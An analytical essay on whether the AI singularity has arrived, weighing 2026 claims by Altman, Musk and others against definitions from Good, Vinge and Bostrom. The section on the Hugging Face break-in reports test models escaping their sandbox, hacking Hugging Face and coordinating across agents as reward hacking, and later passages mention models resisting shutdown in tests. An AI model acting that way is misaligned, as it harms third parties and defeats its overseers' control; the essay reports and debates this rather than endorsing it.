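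The neuroscientist Anil Seth applied the same requirement of breadth to the singularity. He told Live Science that being really good at "even a large number of" things is not enough, and he named common-sense reasoning and acting in the real world as weak points. Enthusiasts also make fairly modest claims, even about AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Zvi reports that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who studies how people use AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", after giving it several ambitious projects.

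People who fear that a superintelligence is close still describe it as a future event. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects the intelligence explosion in 2027.

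### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of current AI, used a list of tasks to argue that the singularity had not arrived. He had drawn it up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

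1. follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about its characters;
2. do the same with a new novel, reading beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the *New York Times*, without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
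6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction;
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
10. translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. A panel of judges will decide the bet, and a task counts if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The bet excludes tasks involving physical action. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the terms favour Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%.

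In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (July 2026), Marcus wrote that current AI could do "no more than two" of the tasks. He didn't say which two. The mathematics of the following months probably weakens his case on task 10, though the agreed test requires the AI to translate the proofs in all 20 papers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as the calibre of discovery that task 9 demands, but Alpöge's part in it would need explaining to the judges. The evidence on tasks 7 and 8 still favours Marcus. Zvi wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing in the same issue that announced the proof.

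A list like this would exclude people too. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults or experts to manage six of the tasks, so a score of eight requires at least two of the four hardest. Larry McMurtry won a Pulitzer Prize for *Lonesome Dove* and shared an Oscar for the screenplay of *Brokeback Mountain*, which covers task 8 and half of task 7. He would still have needed to write legal briefs and 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Possibly nobody alive could score eight. A reader similarly commented under the original post that tasks 7, 8 and 9 verge on superintelligence.

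This makes the list a poor test of AGI, if AGI means matching a capable human. A test of superintelligence can fairly demand more than any one person can do, since a superintelligence has to surpass the best novelist at novels and the best lawyer at briefs. The list is even too easy in one respect, because a book of Pulitzer calibre equals the best human work, while Bostrom's definition requires work far better than that. A system that scored ten out of ten might therefore still not be a superintelligence, and one that scores two or five clearly isn't.

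### The objection that there is no single ladder

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs, and that people learn continuously by acting in the world. In their view, the question of whether people or AI models are more intelligent "does not compute", because an AI model has no body and no stake in anything.

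Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. People need such a scale to call one model a big leap over another. Test scores may put two models in the right order without measuring how far apart they are.

But we wouldn't need a common scale to rank a machine that beat people at everything. Suppose we compare a person and a machine in 100 domains. If the machine is better in all of them, any weighted average of the scores will put it ahead. If it leads in 95 and trails in five, always by one point, a critic can reverse the ranking only by giving those five, on average, more than 19 times the weight of the others. The closer a system comes to winning in every domain, the harder it is to argue that its ranking depends on the choice of scale.

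This answers Riemer and Peter's argument in principle but supports it for the systems of 2026. Those systems far outperform people in some domains and do worse in many others, so their overall rank depends on how the domains are weighted. A machine could also lead in "virtually all" domains, say 95 of 100, and still need people to direct the design of its successor if the remaining five included choosing research projects.

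The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition needs a scale, at least within each domain. In chess, the odds of winning provide one. In other fields, people could ask how long the best human experts would need to match the machine's result. Nobody has such a scale for novels, so it may be impossible to check a claim that a machine "greatly" exceeds the best novelist.

Riemer and Peter might answer that a being with no needs isn't intelligent at all, however well it performs. That use of the word wouldn't affect Good's argument, which depends only on what a machine can do, especially whether it can design better machines.

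### Whether frozen models can improve

Riemer and Peter also say that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are fixed before anyone uses it. The OpenAI model that broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July learned nothing from doing so. Models do help generate training data and write code, but Riemer and Peter say this always happens within a process that people started.

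They are right about the weights, but improvement doesn't have to happen in a running model. Good's argument requires a machine to design a better machine, not to rewrite itself. A series of frozen models, each helping to build a better one, would fit his argument. Some of this is already happening. Mother Jones reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic, as measured by well-specified tests, is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, which makes the finding hard to check.

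A system can also get better while its weights stay the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. An agent that keeps notes, writes new tools or improves its own harness could become more capable in the same way.

Agents also face no technical barrier to changing model weights. OpenAI's agents already succeed in 35% of the tasks that involve launching training runs. In *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), the company Noeri advertises a loop that starts from a freely available model and improves the model, its data and its harness for a particular use. The results are a vendor's claims about specialised tasks, so they show at most that such loops exist.

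The human role in the loop is a stronger objection than the frozen weights, because recursive self-improvement has to run with little or no human direction. A person could still start the process. If someone pressed a button and the machines then designed ten generations of successors alone, that person would not have directed any of the improvements. But OpenAI's researchers still do much more than start the process.

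A system with frozen weights could still be a superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition concerns performance, and a fixed system could perform superbly. But frozen weights may help explain some of the shortfalls of today's systems. An employee learns a great deal in the first six months of a job, while a frozen model can only use the notes somebody gives it.

### Speed, numbers and quality

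Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-level mind sped up, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. This distinction helps explain why today's systems can look superhuman without qualifying as superintelligences. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

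AI systems can already work fast and in large numbers. As an experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents around the clock for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, login screen and file storage, according to Hindustan Times. If 1,000 agents worked the whole time, they worked 192,000 hours in total, or about 96 years of full-time work for one person. A human team would not have needed that much work to build a prototype, so many of those hours must have gone into repetition, checking and failed attempts.

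Yet the speed does not amount even to weak superhumanity, which starts from a mind equal to a human's. Running a system faster lets it do more of what it can already do, but does not give it abilities it lacks. The same thousand agents might produce a thousand poor designs for a new AI test in an hour. Vinge made this point about a dog's mind, and it applies less severely to a mind that is superb at mathematics but has mediocre judgement.

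Teams of people and machines avoid this problem, because the people supply the judgement. Vinge counted such teams among his routes to the singularity. METR measured one case in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It assigned participants one of two Claude models at random and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That gain of about 1.8 times, for one model over another on one task, is useful but some way short of what would indicate a superhuman mind.

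Alpöge and Claude, taken as a pair, would be a better candidate. They would have greatly exceeded every unaided mathematician, though only in mathematics. But an unaided person is a very low standard, since Vinge's PhD holder with a workstation would probably have beaten unaided people on written intelligence tests in 1993.

### Companies, markets and crowds

Several writers have said that the first superintelligences were organisations. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, argued in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019) that nation-states and corporations are hybrid superintelligences, built from people and their technology, with goals that may differ from those of their members. The novelist Charles Stross, in a lecture in December 2017, called corporations very old and very slow AIs. The writer Tim Maly has argued that the singularity already happened and gave us corporations.

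This view has considerable merit. Large companies routinely design and manufacture modern computer chips, which no individual could do. A market combines what millions of buyers and sellers know into a price that none of them could have calculated. Companies outlive their founders, and their owners often find them hard to control. Stross's comparison is instructive for anyone worried about a powerful agent with the wrong goals, whether or not a corporation is intelligent.

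Companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences under the definition in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

A 1999 chess game illustrates the limit of adding people. Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet and had strong young players to advise them. The crowd played far better than its average voter would have, but it still lost to Kasparov, the best individual player.

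Hillis could reply that the crowd was badly organised and that a sensible company would have hired Kasparov. An organisation that hired the best person in every field could match the best human performance in almost all of them. It could greatly exceed that performance only in work that people can divide among themselves, such as building an aircraft or searching for a drug. It would gain much less in work that depends on one person holding the whole problem in mind. A publisher that employed a thousand excellent novelists would produce many excellent novels, but probably none far better than its best novelist could write alone.

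In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Even a single reasoning model, they say, seems to work better when it produces something like an internal debate between different points of view. They reject the picture of the singularity as one godlike mind. They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from societies of people and AI agents that grow as a city does, and they want institutions with checks and balances to govern it.

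Their account fits the thousand agents behind the operating system, and it is closer to the older account than it sounds. Vinge thought that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a society of mind with some very competent parts. A society of agents would count as a superintelligence if its combined performance met the standard, but the first one would be harder to identify because a society grows gradually. The paper adds little evidence that a superintelligence exists today, because it mainly describes how one might form.

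### What a stricter definition has to add

If a superintelligence is anything that does intellectual work no individual could do, the first appeared centuries ago at the latest. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, ran a trading network across half the world that no single merchant could have managed. The first may be older still, since Bostrom remarks in *Superintelligence* that today's humanity might be approaching collective superintelligence compared with humanity in the Pleistocene, and that language, cities, writing and printing may each have greatly increased collective intelligence. On that reading, what Musk and Altman said in July 2026 was correct, but it would also have been correct thousands of years earlier in ancient Uruk.

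To avoid this, a definition has to compare the system with something more capable than one unaided person. Bostrom requires his collective form of superintelligence to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, which includes the best companies and research institutes together with their computers. The comparison also has to be with systems from a fixed date, such as the human organisations of 2020. If "current" always means today, the standard rises whenever the machines improve, and a superintelligence that everybody used would soon stop counting as one.

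The definition must still require breadth, including the ability to do work that can't be divided, because that separates a mind from a well-run firm or a very good chess program. It must also require the ability to design better minds if it is to match the event Good described. Companies have existed for four centuries but have improved their own design only slowly. The industrial revolution, which a defender of Hillis could credit to companies, was an explosion in production, and people still did the thinking.

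These conditions suggest a practical test, because an organisation that had a superintelligence would have no reason, apart from cost, to give any intellectual work to people. OpenAI recently asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. According to OpenAI, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, so the median researcher valued the agents highly but still wanted to keep the other 60% of the team.

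## What those who say it has arrived mean, and what critics answer

In the remarks that started the dispute, neither Altman nor Musk said that a superintelligence exists. Altman had written a year earlier that one was still to come, and Musk claimed only that AI is superhuman at many things. Critics who respond by listing what AI can't yet do may therefore be refuting a claim neither man made.

### The declarations

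Altman (2025) made his fullest statement in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he posted on his blog on 10 June 2025. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In the next sentence he called humanity "close to building digital superintelligence", so he didn't think anyone had built one. The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* quotes his admission that robots are not yet walking the streets and that people still die of disease. He described a loop in which AI's earnings pay for more data centres and chip factories, and expected robots eventually to build more robots. But he called the self-improvement happening then only a "larval version" and, as Shivam points out, distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code with complete autonomy.

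Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said "We've achieved AGI" in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman on 23 March 2026, but AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that nobody can agree on what AGI means and that recent research papers contradict Huang. Huang has since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week, so he isn't among those who say it has arrived.

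Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said around Google's annual developer conference on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". This arguably means that the singularity has begun, but Hassabis also described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, which suggests that it is still to come.

Musk has been saying since January that we are in the singularity, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. On 22 July he replied to a post about recent advances in AI. Shivam describes him as endorsing Altman's framing, but Musk wrote that reply three days before Altman's podcast interview came out. He later repeated that we are in the singularity and added that "AI is already superhuman at many things".

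In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and then, "This is the moment." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about such a moment over lunch without taking it seriously. He expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world".

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Sense that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Altman | "the takeoff has started" | A long transition has begun, with superintelligence still ahead |
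| 23 March 2026 | Huang | "We've achieved AGI" | AGI exists |
| 20 May 2026 | Hassabis | "in the foothills of the singularity" | The singularity is near but has not arrived |
| January to July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear, perhaps a long transition |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | A long transition has begun |

### Why a long transition fits Altman best

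Journalists interpreted Altman's claim differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) described the singularity as the moment when AI gets better results than people can. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* said he had clarified that we are moving into the singularity gradually.

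The last reading fits best with the rest of what he has said. In 2025 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in every area by 2030, which makes little sense if he thinks it already has. He also doesn't seem to mean that we can no longer foresee the future. His essay is full of forecasts for the 2030s, and if he believed nobody could see past the singularity, he would have no grounds for calling it "hugely positive". The self-improvement reading fits somewhat better, since he believes an early form of it has begun, but he was careful to say how limited that form was.

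Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this gradual change with Kurzweil's singularity, describing the latter as an unmistakable break. The contrast is probably too sharp, because Kurzweil also expects progress to follow a smooth curve. The two differ more clearly on timing, since Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045, while Altman applies the term to the present, when most people's daily lives have changed little.

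Vinge's soft takeoff is another close match, since he allowed that people might argue over exactly when it began. But he still expected it to produce a superhuman mind. If AI progress stalled next year, Altman would have to explain what he meant by saying we were "in" the singularity.

Musk's claim is harder to interpret. Being superhuman at many things is a low standard, since even a pocket calculator outperforms people at many sums. He was replying to a list of events, so he may have meant only that remarkable things have started happening quickly.

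Neither man appears to have withdrawn the claim. In November, *Fortune* published a set of articles under the heading "Welcome to the Singularity". Its article *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes Altman as saying in a September interview that he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved alignment well enough to go on training. He sounds more worried than he did in July, but he was talking about safety, not about whether the singularity had begun.

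### The Hugging Face break-in

People most often cite an event from July 2026 as a sign of the singularity. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them with the test. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over several days. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

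James Barrat, an author who has warned about AI for years, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman. He took the break-in as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

The agents showed independence in how they pursued their task, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but people had given them the task. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge, told *Fortune* that their behavior was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way the people who set the task didn't intend. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that part of the singularity would be AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, and "that didn't happen at all".

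The evidence about control is more mixed. OpenAI could still shut the models down, as Jackson said. But Ó hÉigeartaigh told Al Jazeera that the attack went on for several days before OpenAI's staff realised the model had reached the open internet, and staff can't shut down a model to stop a break-in they don't know about. He thought a more capable model could use such a delay to find a way to avoid being shut down, though current models probably could not.

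Several critics blamed the incident on poor security. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that it showed "incompetence on both sides". He and his colleagues had designed a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work on confidential data behind two firewalls, and he saw no reason why OpenAI couldn't have contained its test as well. Marcus called the incident a drill that a human at OpenAI had launched and thought a physical firewall would have prevented it.

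They are probably right about why the models got out, but it is less clear that the models did as little as they suggest. Crowcroft dismissed the attack as "script kiddie automation", meaning crude hacking with other people's tools, but OpenAI said the models had found a previously unknown flaw. He and Marcus also commented before METR described how many agents had worked together.

Even so, the break-in is weak evidence for a singularity under either definition. Skilled human hackers break into companies too, so the attack doesn't show an intellect greater than any human's, and hacking is only one domain. The models didn't design better successors either. As for prediction, OpenAI failed to foresee this attack, but researchers had warned for years that AI systems would cheat on tests if cheating raised their scores.

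Barrat's argument depends on a third criterion, loss of control, which doesn't require much intelligence. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a small program that nobody would call a mind, and he lost control of it. It copied itself across thousands of computers, far more aggressively than he had intended.

### What the researchers replied

Business Insider asked several people about Altman's claim, and Shivam reports five of their answers. Only Barrat agreed. Five people chosen by a reporter are not a representative sample, so their reasons matter more than how many agreed.

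Stuart Russell said he didn't believe the threshold had been met and didn't think Altman believed it either. A month earlier, Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Altman's own timetable is a good argument against the claim that AI is already improving itself without people, but a weaker one against the claim that a long transition has begun, since such a transition could include the two years before that date.

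"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The pace of new releases illustrates his point. According to *Forbes* figures that Shivam cites, Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model and 73 to the one after that. A company decides what deserves a new version number, so it could halve the interval between models by releasing every improvement in two parts.

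Bostrom, who also made the comparison with falling into a black hole, saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He said that current systems lack continual learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". An experiment at Anthropic may be an example of those first stirrings. Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the available gap in performance, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

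Bostrom's "first stirrings" and Altman's "larval version" describe almost the same situation. The two men seem to disagree mainly about whether the word "singularity" covers the early part of the process or only what it might lead to.

Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that their apparent purposes come from the people who set their objectives. He may be right, but neither definition requires a machine to want anything or to set its own goals, as Jackson demands. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and a machine that did whatever people asked could still far surpass them.

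Crowcroft accepted that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, and gave the example of OpenAI and a University College London professor using agents to rewrite the software that moves data around OpenAI's data centres. He added that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have done so since the first compilers, which turn code people write into instructions a machine can run. This is a fair answer to anyone who counts every use of AI in AI research as recursive self-improvement. It wouldn't apply to a system that chose its own research projects, because a person still decides what program to write when using a compiler.

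Marcus complained that none of the speakers had defined the term and that, as far as he knew, nobody else had asked them to. He tried several definitions himself and argued that none had been met. We can still switch AI off, so technology has not escaped human control. People have not merged with computers, and the age of abundance that Musk promises hasn't come. Marcus also cited employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were now hiring again. This suggests that AI can't yet do many ordinary jobs cheaply and well, which is evidence that superintelligence hasn't arrived. It is weaker evidence against the prediction definition, because employers could be hiring even in a world that nobody can forecast.

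He is largely right that the speakers left the word undefined. His charge that Altman's 2025 essay contradicts itself is less fair, because someone can consistently say that a takeoff has started and that superintelligence is still to come. The essay's weakness is instead that Altman gave no test for whether a takeoff has started, so readers can't check his claim.

Some academics came closer to Altman's view. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have been reached, because AI can solve mathematical problems that humans can't. He had some reason to be impressed, since that month Anthropic's Fable 5 had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for decades. But a superintelligence would have to lead in many other fields too.

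Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred Hassabis's version. He understands the singularity as the point when AI transforms civilisation in ways that people cannot control or predict, most likely through recursive self-improvement. "We aren't there yet," he told Al Jazeera.

### A narrower Vinge

Some critics define the singularity more strictly than Vinge did. Riemer and Peter write that the term has a precise meaning, and that Vinge defined it in 1993 as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself. They argue that today's models meet neither condition.

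Vinge's essay is broader than this, since his four routes include enhanced people as well as machines. He expected the greater intelligence to create still greater ones, but usually presented that as a consequence. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* is closer to his wording on this point. It forecast that people would have the technology to create an intelligence surpassing our own.

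The same essay gives Riemer and Peter some support, since Vinge at one point calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. Their conclusion also still holds after the correction, because nobody has shown that any of Vinge's other routes has produced a superhuman intelligence. But the correction changes what people should watch for. If a drug or a brain implant made someone far more intelligent than any other person, Vinge's singularity would have arrived, even though Riemer and Peter's two conditions would not have been met.

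### How much the insiders' word is worth

Altman and Hassabis see systems that outsiders can't. OpenAI had not yet released Astra at the time of the podcast. According to Axios, the company briefed officials in Washington about it soon afterwards and said Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

This advantage doesn't last long. OpenAI has since released Astra and a successor, and outsiders have found that both still do badly at many kinds of work. Unless Altman was thinking of a model that OpenAI is still holding back, what he had seen in July was impressive but not a superintelligence. He still knows far better than Russell how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI, but his position gives him no special knowledge of what "singularity" means.

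Altman also has a product to sell. An AFP article in Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers see company leaders' predictions of human-level AI as marketing spin, and that these predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. In *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Hoque calls Altman "the man selling the machines". Crowcroft thought Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

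Altman may also have had a competitive motive. On the podcast he called the "alternative visions painted by other companies" terrifying. He named nobody, but Al Jazeera notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is known for such warnings. If the singularity has already begun and is going well, those warnings would look exaggerated. Zvi had made a similar complaint about the 2025 essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accusing Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, in his view, by default it won't be.

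Financial interest doesn't explain who uses the word, though. Amodei's company also needs investors, but he avoids "singularity" and says "the AI exponential" instead. Huang profits enormously from the AI boom, yet he calls the whole subject made up.

Some evidence also suggests that the insiders mean what they say. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his claim that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives choose their words to sound sensible in public but admit to more fear in private. He also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so his claims are hard to read as advertising. But he described the companies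 as "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", which suggests that they haven't reached it yet.

Careers and investments support a similar conclusion. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims eventually to automate machine learning research. Lilian Weng left a company she had co-founded to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement. People risk more in decisions like these than in a remark on a podcast, so the decisions are better evidence of what they believe. They suggest that well-informed people think AI research can be automated soon, but that it hasn't been yet, since there would otherwise be little point in founding a company to do it.

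Agreement among insiders is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, even when they are sincere. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to work on it, so agreement within a company may reflect only who applied for jobs there. Critics have something at stake too: Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting current AI, and he has an ongoing bet on its failures.

### What depends on the word

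If the singularity is a point of no return and we have passed it, we can no longer avoid it or prepare for it. In the weeks around Altman's remark, many people were asking governments to do one or the other.

- On 4 June, according to Al Jazeera, Anthropic argued that people should have a way to slow AI development down or halt it for a while.
- In July more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing it, in case automated research starts to compound faster than institutions can follow. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said that no company was willing to stop on its own.
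- On 23 July two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to make it possible to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models.

Support for a slowdown has continued. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

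These proposals make sense only if people can still affect what happens. In Altman's gradual sense of "singularity," they can, because the transition has only begun and most of the important decisions about what to build are still open. The danger is that when he says "we are in the singularity," the public will think he means that the threshold is already behind us. A legislator who believed that might reasonably give up on a law meant to keep us from crossing it. Altman's image of an event horizon makes the misunderstanding more likely, because it suggests a point of no return.

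Ó hÉigeartaigh drew the opposite lesson, telling Al Jazeera that people won't be able to control much once AI reaches the singularity, so they need to plan before then, with more oversight from governments and outside auditors. He supported a kill switch but doubted it would be enough. In tests, the most advanced models already often try to avoid being shut down, so he wanted developers to combine the switch with careful monitoring and research on making models accept being shut down.

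The critics' answer that "we aren't there yet" risks suggesting that people can wait. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, found no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. But he thought that today's AI already raises the questions a true singularity would force us to answer, such as who controls increasingly autonomous systems and where human authority must be final. He advised business owners to find out what their systems can do without supervision, and to decide what evidence would show that the systems' autonomy was growing faster than the owners' controls.

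The word "singularity" can also affect whom people blame. Riemer and Peter object to describing the Hugging Face models as agents that went "rogue", because this blames the technology and excuses OpenAI's engineering. Calling the break-in a sign of the singularity can similarly make it sound inevitable. If it was a security failure, an investigator can ask who decided to reduce the safeguards, who failed to notice the attack for days, and why.
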